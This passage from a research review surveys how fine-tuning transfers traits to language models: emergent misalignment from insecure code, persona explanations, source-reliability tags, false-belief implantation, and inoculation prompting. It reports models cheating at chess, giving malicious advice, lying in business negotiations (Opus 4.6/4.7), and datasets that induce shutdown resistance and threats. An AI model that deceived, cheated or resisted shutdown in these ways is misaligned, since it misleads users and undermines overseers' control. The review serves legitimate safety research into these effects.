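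Student models can also pick up harmful behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to tamper with chess games in order to win, then had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. The researchers used LoRA to train the students on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which carry more information than the text alone.

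Ordinary distillation shares some of these conditions. It often uses far more than 10,000 different examples, which should strengthen transfer. The student may also start from the same weights as the teacher, as when a developer trains one version of a model on another version's answers. But many students have teachers from other model families, as two of the AllSpark Team's three students did, and then much less transfers. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, and it named the cat in only a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student of the same teacher.

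Other conditions are less favourable to transfer. Ordinary training data usually mixes several sources, and Feng and colleagues found that adding clean answers weakened phantom transfer. Users also write their own system prompts, which may differ from those used in training. A different prompt could hide a trait in one product and reveal it in another, so a test under a single prompt might miss it.

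Nobody appears to have measured how much these conditions matter together in full-scale training. Doing so would require training all the weights of a large model on a realistic mixture of a teacher's answers, training a control on answers from the same teacher without the trait, and testing both students under unfamiliar system prompts, before and after any reinforcement learning. Ideally, the teacher would have picked up the trait in its own training, since almost all of the experiments so far have used traits that researchers installed on purpose. Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings hold for on-policy self-distillation.

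## Narrow examples that change a model's wider conduct

Some training sets have an odd feature that a reader can see, such as security holes in code. A model fine-tuned on that code may start to behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. The owl example is different because no reader could tell from a list of numbers that the model that wrote it was prompted about owls.

### Insecure code

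Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and other models on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws the requests had not asked for. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one example, in which the user supplies the start of a program that fetches alerts from a web address. The answer adds a check that the address belongs to the user's company, but a dot in the check can match any character, so an attacker with a similar-looking address can get through.

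After this training, the models wrote insecure code, as expected. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in settings unrelated to code. Broad misconduct that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples is called *emergent misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues tested for emergent misalignment with eight general questions. The usual measure is the percentage of answers that are both misaligned and coherent, which excludes nonsense. The rate varies widely between experiments. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave such answers 4.5% of the time after Li and colleagues trained it on bad medical advice, while the models in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reached 27.7%. Even a badly affected model may therefore answer most questions normally.

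*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the main control, fine-tuning on secure code, did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. The secure-code control is important because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, as Shimabucoro and colleagues suspected when their students became more toxic. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also distinguishes this weakening from emergent misalignment. A model with weakened safety training refuses fewer harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model may behave badly without being asked.

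Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. It even appeared after training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes. In one eccentric but harmless example, the user asks what music the assistant likes, and it answers that it has "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos".

### Old names for birds

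In another experiment from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it would give the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

This case shows more clearly than the insecure code how an incidental feature can affect a model's wider conduct. An old name can identify a bird just as well as a modern one, so a trainer could update the names without making the answers worse. But the old names also suggest a period, and the model's answers on other subjects began to reflect that period.

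A model that merely copied the feature would only use old bird names. The demonstrations did not mention the number of states. The model had generalized from the names to other things that usually go with them. A researcher who counted only old bird names, or only flaws in code, would miss most of the change. The effect is also hard to anticipate, because the trainer has to guess what else a feature goes with.

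The effect comes from a feature in the text itself, so unlike subliminal learning, it doesn't depend on a teacher with the same starting weights as the student. Models from different families respond to the feature in similar ways.

### What kind of author would write this

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for both results. To predict the text used in pretraining, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds write. Later training then refines one character, the helpful assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence of what the assistant is like. People who put security holes in other people's programs are less likely to be well-meaning, and people who use archaic bird names are more likely to have lived long ago. Training on such examples should make the assistant resemble those people in other respects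 too.

Marks and colleagues describe this in words, but the idea has the same form as Bayes' rule in Buchsbaum and colleagues' model of children watching a demonstrator. For a character c and examples with prompts xᵢ and responses yᵢ,

p(c | examples) ∝ p(c) · ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of programmers are competent and honest, 9% are careless and 1% are malicious. The competent ones leave a security hole in 5% of their answers, the careless ones in 50% and the malicious ones in 95%. The table shows how likely a programmer is to be each type after giving several insecure answers in a row.

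| Insecure answers in a row | Competent and honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 7% | 67% | 27% |
| 5 | 0% | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

One or two insecure answers suggest carelessness, but a long unbroken run suggests malice, because even careless programmers sometimes write secure code. This may be why a training set full of flawed answers makes a model malicious and not just sloppy. But the result depends on the invented numbers. If malicious programmers only occasionally added security holes, the same run would suggest carelessness. It's also unclear how closely gradient descent approximates this calculation.

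A pretrained model has learned which kinds of statements tend to come from the same kind of person. Fine-tuning can use that knowledge even though the loss has no term for an author's purpose.

#### Evidence for the account

If training examples serve as evidence about a character, statements about the character should have an effect too. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never trained on an example of this.

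Wang and colleagues also looked inside versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through fine-tuning, and found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger than before the fine-tuning. Strengthening this pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened something the model had already learned from stories and other writing.

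*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides the best causal evidence. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activations that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common and that existed before any fine-tuning. Removing the activations' component along these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding that component to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

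The same researchers tested whether broad misconduct arises only because training happens to change weights that also govern unrelated behaviour. They removed the same directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, but the rate hardly changed, at 26.6%. They also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased misalignment. This fits the character account well, since someone who gives bad advice on several subjects is more likely to be a bad person than someone who gives it on one.

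These experiments show that the model needs something it learned in pretraining, which may or may not be a character. The directions might represent harmful content in general, in which case removing them would have the same effect.

Some model behavior looks unlike that of any human character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and certain strings of gibberish make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think the model is then portraying its character badly, as an author who doesn't know the relevant facts might. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but if every departure from the character can count as poor portrayal, the account becomes hard to refute, much like the first version of rational imitation in infants. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

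### Nearness to the training data

Li and colleagues reject the idea of an evil character and argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, which is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. They measured resemblance inside the model before fine-tuning, as

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

Here h(x) is the model's internal activation at the end of prompt x, and μ is the average activation over the training prompts. The researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or one of three sets of bad advice, using 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each fine-tuned model answered 822 prompts from real users that allowed for an evil answer, and a judge model scored how evil each answer was from 0 to 100.

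The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. Distances measured before training therefore predicted where most of the misconduct would appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted a model's alignment scores on particular prompts from its activations before fine-tuning.

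The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how predictable a single answer is. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes noise. They also used the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, although they found the pattern in many layers. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60).

A further experiment changed the form of the training examples but not their content. The answer about recorder solos, for instance, became the output of a short function that returns a favourite kind of music. Models trained on content written as advice misbehaved more than models trained on the same content written as code, and changing the format lowered the rate of misbehaviour by 52.5% on average. The format should have made less difference if only the character implied by the content mattered.

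Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models whose system prompt told them to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the evil prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. But the −0.08 average includes opposite results: 0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where fine-tuning gave almost the same figure, −0.65. An openly evil character may also differ from the kind of person who quietly writes insecure code, so the comparison rules out only a crude version of the character account.

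A greater difficulty for Li and colleagues is that distance helps predict where a model will misbehave, but not how it will misbehave. Insecure code contains no threats or malicious advice, so nearness alone doesn't explain why answers to nearby questions contain them.

When they added random tokens to the end of the eight original questions, the average evil score for the same question varied by 50 to 75 points, which neither account easily explains. A person's character wouldn't change because of a stray word, and distance from the training data didn't reliably predict the changes. A direction they fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

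### Whether all misaligned models change in the same way

Other researchers look for an explanation in the geometry of a model's internal representations. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had all changed in nearly the same direction. According to *Follow the Gradient*, they argue that a general change towards misconduct is more stable and gives a lower loss than a change limited to the training task. Training would then favour the general change even if the data contained only one kind of bad answer. Feng and colleagues explained the transfer of hidden preferences similarly.

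*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds some support, reporting that the same three attention heads ranked in the top five for their role in misalignment in every fine-tuned model.

Li and colleagues dispute that the direction is general. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%. Much of the similarity that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore be due to their datasets all consisting of advice.

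This doesn't quite contradict the finding that four kinds of bad data share a set of directions, because those directions come from the model before fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues compared models afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as unresolved and notes that differences between studies make it hard to test the explanations against one another.

The accounts are partly compatible. A model might generalize through characters it learned in pretraining, show those characters mostly on prompts that resemble its training data, and rely on a few directions in its activations to do so. Researchers disagree most sharply about which of these accounts would let a trainer predict the side effects of a new dataset.

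### How well people can predict side effects

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when training updates all of a model's layers, plotting the rate at which a persona appears outside the training subject against its rate within the subject often gives a regular curve. To use this curve, a trainer must already know which persona to look for. In the same paper, when training updated only a few layers, an unsafe persona spread more if those layers came early in the model.

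In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at the research group Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether people can tell from training data alone how it will change a model's behaviour. They published 6,575 small training sets that each make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed, preferring academia or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Many of the sets look like ordinary training data. One contains everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

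The effects often carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues chose the datasets for their effects on a small Qwen model, then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on them. In 72% of cases, a dataset significantly raised the same behaviour in all five. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effect AI auditors had correctly predicted and 53% for those whose effect no auditor had correctly predicted, so the less obvious effects depend more on the model.

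In the test of human prediction, 21 machine-learning researchers made 168 guesses about 64 of the datasets. For each guess, they read examples from a dataset and chose which of the eight behaviours the data would bring out.

| Who guessed | Named any behaviour the data induced | Named the behaviour it was chosen for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

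Random guessing does so well in the middle column because the datasets induced, on average, about half of the eight behaviours. Ye and colleagues adopted this scoring method after the study, when they found that most datasets had several effects. By either measure, the researchers did only slightly better than chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but part of its 86% came from one common answer. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also induced. Someone who always gave that answer would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the researchers were. Ye and colleagues think the behaviour was so common because fine-tuning made the models less likely to answer questions about shutdown with a stock disclaimer. If so, many of the successful guesses identified a general effect of fine-tuning rather than anything particular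 in the data. The 57% is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could infer a specific effect from the examples. Larger models were not always better at this.

The collection also can't show how often ordinary training data has surprising effects, because Ye and colleagues kept only datasets that had the effect they were looking for. Each set has only about 150 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained a model on the same data again.

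### Business training for Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the previous model, Opus 4.7, received training focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

The change seems to have had a drawback. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. The table shows the final balances at two settings for the model's effort.

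| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the troubling conduct that earlier models had shown in the simulation. But the model was easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents, and Anthropic attributes its lower earnings to these weaknesses.

Opus 4.8 also did better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's general tests of honesty. On a test of overconfidence, for example, it behaved badly a tenth as often. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing the business training, because the models may differ in other ways and Anthropic does not report that training's effect separately.

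This case may also differ from the insecure code in two ways. First, Anthropic cites it as an effect of "training environments", a term that usually refers to reinforcement learning, so Opus 4.7 may have learned from rewards instead of demonstrations. Second, dishonesty may not have been incidental to the task. Marks and colleagues report that the earlier Opus 4.6 lied in negotiations to lower its costs when it ran a simulated business for profit. A model trained to bargain well could learn to deceive because deception works, and then deceive in other settings.

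Removing the training can't settle this, because doing so removed both the bargaining skill and whatever had encouraged dishonesty. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical.

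## Whether models learn more from sources marked as reliable

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student model to make every response in the training set more probable. The model can't leave out a step because it doubts the source, as a child can when copying an adult. In that sense, fine-tuning makes every demonstration authoritative, whoever wrote it. Doubt even has the opposite effect, because training pushes hardest to raise the probability of the tokens the model finds least probable.

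The student may still learn differently when each example is labeled with its source. If a label c precedes the prompt x, the loss becomes −log p(y | c, x), and a student that fits the data perfectly learns separate answers for each label. Suppose half of the demonstrations for a question come from an expert who answers 24 and half from a novice who answers 26. A student trained without labels gives each answer half the time, while one trained with labels answers 24 after the expert's label and 26 after the novice's. The loss doesn't determine what the student trained with labels answers when the prompt has no label, or how much it uses the expert's statements when answering other questions.

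Marking a source as reliable might lead a model to learn facts from it more readily, copy its habits more closely, or defer to it when a prompt names it. Researchers have tested the first and last of these effects, but nobody appears to have tested whether a fine-tuned model copies a trusted source's habits more than those of other sources.

### Random tags that become signs of reliability

The main evidence that models learn more from reliable sources comes from an experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023). The researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, for example xyz to Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the alias, for example that xyz was a queen. The two were always in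 separate examples, so the model had to connect them itself.

Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For instance, an unreliable definition might link abc to Socrates while the answers placed abc in the UK.

In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. All the definitions were correct and there were no questions, so nothing in this stage trained the model to treat the tags differently. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if their definitions had the reliable tag. They call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage had changed how the model learned in the second.

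Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant, based on 20 runs. The gap was wider for questions about who an alias stood for than for questions about facts about that person. The loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so the model had learned to reproduce both kinds equally well. However, it made less use of the definitions tagged as unreliable elsewhere.

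In another version, the tags were only partly reliable. When they were right half the time, the model treated the two tags alike. The experiment's closest parallel to copying an expert's mistake came when the tags were right 95% of the time. The model then relied more on false definitions with the usually reliable tag than on true definitions with the usually unreliable one, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted the false definitions.

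Some of the new definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen, and it identified the people in those definitions better than the people in definitions with the reliable tag. This result doesn't fit the idea of trust very well, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why it happened. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable source, but that wouldn't explain why the unfamiliar tag led to better results than the reliable one. The reliable tag did lead to better results when the model trained on all the data in a single stage.

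The researchers' preferred explanation concerns gradients. If training takes a small step of size η on a definition D, the loss on a question Q changes by about

−η ∇L_D · ∇L_Q

Training on a definition helps the model answer its question most when the gradients for the two point in similar directions. Before the second stage began, these gradients were already more similar for new definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag, so the model would learn more from text with the reliable tag.

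The model probably doesn't retrieve the tag when it answers. A simple classifier could not identify which tag had introduced the alias from the model's activations during a question. In this respect, the model would differ from a person who remembers both a claim and hearing it from someone untrustworthy.

The effect also appeared in other language models and in a small image classifier, though in Pythia it became noticeable only at about a billion parameters. All the datasets were artificial.

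### Web addresses and quality scores

Real documents have labels too, such as the address of the website they come from. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a model could store when its training data also contained junk. In one case, the junk reduced the number by a factor of 20, but by only a factor of two when they put a special token before all the useful text. Without the token, the reduction was still about a factor of three even when the model saw the useful facts 300 times.

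Nobody told the model what the token meant. But as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, the useful text was useful because it often returned to the same subjects, not because it agreed with other evidence. The experiment therefore shows that a label can help a model find facts worth memorizing, but this is not quite the same as identifying a reliable source.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its real web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, they left the domains out so that the models would also work without them. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks, with no domain in the test prompts.

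| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| None, with 50% more training data | 56.7 |
| Web domain | 56.7 |
| A random string in place of each domain | 56.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A topic written by another model | 56.6 |
| Web domain, kept until the end of training | 50.3 |

Adding the domains helped about as much as training on 50% more data, although Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Random strings worked just as well as domains, so the benefit doesn't depend on knowing that Wikipedia has a better reputation than some other site. The label may only need to show which documents belong together. The last row shows that a model trained with domains until the end did much worse when they were missing.

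A domain in the test prompt can also change the answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model trained with domains scored 54.7% with no domain in the prompt and 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com. After the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, it scored 53.6%. The model may be treating factmonster.com as more reliable, or it may only be continuing the kind of page typical of each address.

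Explicit quality ratings have helped less reliably than web addresses, even though a rating should be a more direct reason for trust. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion, while quality scores and topics made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained quality scores can speed up training, but coarse scores placed before the text can't. If models trusted documents more because of a high score, even coarse scores should have helped a little.

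*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, a 2025 study of artificial grammars, found that training with labels made models worse at inferring a text's hidden type from a short prompt. With a longer prompt, they did about as well as models trained without labels.

All of these experiments concern pretraining, and Gao and colleagues did not study how the labels interact with later fine-tuning.

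### Documents labelled as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that plainly stating that a document is false mostly doesn't keep a model from believing it. This is evidence against the idea that models learn less from bad sources. For each false claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that supported it. Some claims were plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After this training, the model usually treated the plausible claims as true and often defended them when another model argued against them.

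The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document, saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both versions weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. A prefix that attributed the documents to "Makebelievistan" was no more effective. When asked directly, models easily recognized that documents with these disclaimers were untrustworthy, but they evidently didn't apply that judgement during training.

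Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite well-known experts and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model believed the claims equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent expertise may not be the reason.

These results don't necessarily contradict the experiment with random tags. In that experiment, the model had trained on many questions that it could answer better by relying on one tag and not the other. In Slocum and colleagues' data, nothing penalized the model for ignoring the disclaimer, and it had to predict the rest of the document either way. The amount of text was also very different. If a model learns slightly less from text marked as unreliable, the difference could matter for an alias with a single definition but be undetectable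 when 40,000 documents repeat the same claim.

In one test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", which already have a meaning, and skipped the first stage. The model was better at identifying the people in the "is" definitions, but no better at answering questions about their lives. Ordinary words can therefore have a limited effect even when the model hasn't first learned which tag is reliable.

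The disclaimers resemble the warning that failed to stop children from copying silly steps, but the two cases differ in several ways. The children heard an instruction just before their turn, whereas the disclaimer was only a statement in the training text and was absent when the researchers tested the model. A child could also ignore the adult and go straight for the prize, but the training loss doesn't reward a model for rejecting a document. Plausibility mattered in both cases. Children left out a useless step when a visible gap made it physically implausible, and the disclaimers worked only against claims that conflicted with basic knowledge.

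#### Pretending instead of believing

Slocum and colleagues did find one kind of framing that stopped the model from believing the claims. They rewrote the material as conversations and added a system prompt that listed the claims, called them false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When tested without that prompt, the model believed none of them. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents blocked belief in egregious claims but only weakened belief in the others.

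Slocum and colleagues think that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A simpler possibility is that training didn't store the claims in the model's weights because they were already in the prompt. The longer disclaimer counts against this explanation, since it also summarized the claims but didn't prevent belief. But that disclaimer appeared in documents, where the instruction to pretend was weaker too, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

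The system prompt given to a teacher model can affect what a student model learns, even when the student never sees the prompt. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) generated two sets of answers about each of 12 recent news events, both asserting the same false outcome. For one set, they used a system prompt instructing the model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they used a prompt describing a world in which the outcome was true, along with its consequences. They removed both prompts before fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on the answers.

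They estimated belief with a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate how true the model represents a statement to be. Models trained on the answers from the coherent world generally came to rank the false outcome above the true one. Models trained on the instructed answers also asserted the false outcome, but tended to keep representing the true one as true. These models also gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 events.

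The framing could affect the student only through the wording of the answers, and a classifier using only word counts could tell the two sets of answers apart. The student may therefore have learned from fuller explanations in one set rather than from signs that the teacher was sincere. In either case, a student's beliefs can depend on which of two teachers it learns from, even when both assert the same thing.

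### Deferring to a mark or a named source

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to follow a mark of quality even when it marks a wrong answer. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models on CommonsenseQA questions in which "(Reward: 5)" followed the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" followed each of the others. Every target answer was correct. At test time, they moved the high score to a wrong option and counted how often each model chose it.

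| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options marked "Reward" | 97.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Options marked "Florp" | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| No marks | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |

The invented word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward", so the effect did not depend on the mark meaning praise. The models still answered most questions correctly without the mark, with an average accuracy of 72% to 78%, which means an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

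Even with an added instruction to ignore the marks, Qwen still followed the misleading one on 97% of questions and Gemma on all of them. Qwen also followed marks it had not been trained on. It chose a wrong option 80% of the time when that option was labeled "Quality: High", and 91% of the time when it had the best star rating.

On a set of science questions, Qwen followed a misleading mark 95% of the time if the mark had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if it had been right half the time. The wording of the marks also matters when they conflict. When a wrong option was marked with the high reward and the right one with the words "Correct answer", Qwen followed the reward only 14% of the time.

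Here the model follows a mark on an answer, which doesn't show that it learns more from a trusted teacher. In training, following the mark and solving the problem always led to the same response, so nothing in the training data indicated that the mark could be wrong.

Models also defer to sources in a prompt without any such fine-tuning. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt for a four-option question reports the choice of an "independent predictor" and how often that predictor is right. If it is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of its choice by

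3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25%, the factor is 1, so the hint carries no information and the model should ignore it. At r = 0%, the factor is 0, so the model should rule out the predictor's choice. In both cases, the two models tested, a Gemma and a Qwen, shifted substantially towards that choice. They may have been responding to the mere mention of an option as much as to any authority.

Models also have systematic preferences among named sources, according to work by Khan and colleagues cited in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026). *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) sets out a careful way to measure these preferences, using conflicting but equally plausible claims from sources such as newspapers, governments and social media users. Such preferences show how a model uses a source in its prompt, but not how much it would learn from that source in training.

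### Copying the habits of a trusted source

The design with random tags could be adapted to test whether students copy habits more from reliable teachers. Two teachers would answer the same kinds of questions under different tags, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. In a second stage, both would answer new questions correctly, and each would add its own harmless habit, such as a particular opening phrase. The experimenter would then remove the tags and count how often the student used each habit. A second run would swap the habits between the teachers.

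*OpenChat* (2023) describes the closest existing method, which labels each conversation in a fine-tuning set by its teacher, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. But the trainer also assigns a higher reward to GPT-4's answers, so the student doesn't have to learn which teacher is better. The method is designed to improve answers overall and does not separate a teacher's knowledge from its mannerisms.

The debate experiment by Wynn and colleagues concerns habits but involves no fine-tuning. The group refuses to answer a newcomer who breaks its rule, and this is evidence of which convention the group's authority supports. One of the 48 rules was to begin with "Great question!", and newcomers followed it about 52% of the time, averaged over several models and methods.

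Newcomers did not learn the rules from a memory of up to ten earlier discussions alone. They did better when a second model edited their messages. In some setups, that model first wrote down the rule it had inferred, which shows where the process went wrong. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning bolt symbol, but the written version also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were habits of individual agents. More accurate descriptions of the rule did not reduce copying of such habits.

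How well the models learned a convention also depended on details unrelated to the group. When Qwen3-8B edited the messages to match earlier transcripts, newcomers followed a rule to start messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed an otherwise identical rule for "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

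## Explaining a demonstration's flaw in the training prompt

A trainer who can't remove a flaw from the training examples can still change the prompts paired with them. Betley and colleagues did this in a control for their experiment on insecure code. They kept the flawed answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a good reason, such as needing examples for a security class. GPT-4o trained with the original requests gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Models trained with the rewritten requests did not become broadly misaligned.

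Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that models trained with the new requests still learned to write insecure code, about as often as models trained with the original requests. So the new requests changed what else the models learned from the flaw but didn't stop them from copying it.

Explaining a flaw in the training prompt resembles rational imitation, in which infants copied a woman's odd way of lighting a lamp less often when a blanket occupied her hands. In both cases, the act stays the same and the situation provides a harmless reason for it. But many of the infants left out the odd act, which a model in supervised fine-tuning can't do.

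The Bayesian calculation about programmers gives the same result as the control. Insecure answers were evidence of malice there because honest programmers rarely write them unasked, but honest programmers will also write an insecure example if a teacher asks for one. If all three types of programmer comply 95% of the time, each answer is equally likely to come from any of them, and the malicious share after ten answers is still 1% instead of 99%.

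Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the control data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they put the questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the message. In GPT-4.1, at least, the rewritten requests had confined some of the misalignment to prompts that resembled them.

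The control also doesn't show which part of the new requests mattered, because the requests asked for the flaw and also gave a reason for it.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

In October 2025, two groups published a technique they called *inoculation prompting*, which needs only a request for the unwanted trait. The trainer adds this request to the training prompts as an instruction, fine-tunes the model as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

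Suppose a teacher's answers are all playful and brief, and the trainer wants a student that is playful but writes at normal length. The trainer adds "Answer briefly" to every training prompt and leaves the answers unchanged. After training, users' prompts don't contain that line. If the method works, the student is playful without being unusually brief, even though every playful answer it was trained on was brief.

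A toy model shows why this might happen. Let the probability that an answer is brief be

p(brief) = σ(b + c·z)

Here σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns a score into a probability, and z is 1 if the prompt asks for brevity and 0 if it doesn't. The weight b is the model's general tendency to be brief, and c is how much the request adds. If b = −3 and c = 6, the untrained model is brief about 5% of the time without the request and 95% of the time with it. Playfulness has its own weights, −3 and 0. The second is 0 because asking for brevity doesn't make the untrained model more playful.

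One training step of size η on a brief answer raises b by η(1 − p), and raises c by the same amount if the request is present. The first step raises b by 0.95η without the request but by only 0.05η with it, because the model was already likely to be brief. The table shows the result of training until both traits appear in 99% of answers to the training prompts.

| Trait | Before training, no request | Trained and tested without the request | Trained with the request, tested without it | Trained and tested with the request |
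|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 5% | 99% | 10% | 99% |
| Playful | 5% | 99% | 69% | 99% |

The numbers are invented and a real model has far more than four weights, but experiments have found all the patterns in the last two columns. The unwanted trait mostly disappears, but it returns when the request is put back in the prompt. The wanted trait also gets weaker, because part of it comes to depend on the request.

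### Capitals, shortcuts and hostile replies

Tan and colleagues ran an experiment much like this example. They trained models on maths answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters, then tested them on ordinary prompts. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B when the test prompt instructed it to be a helpful, concise assistant.

| Instruction in training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
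|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

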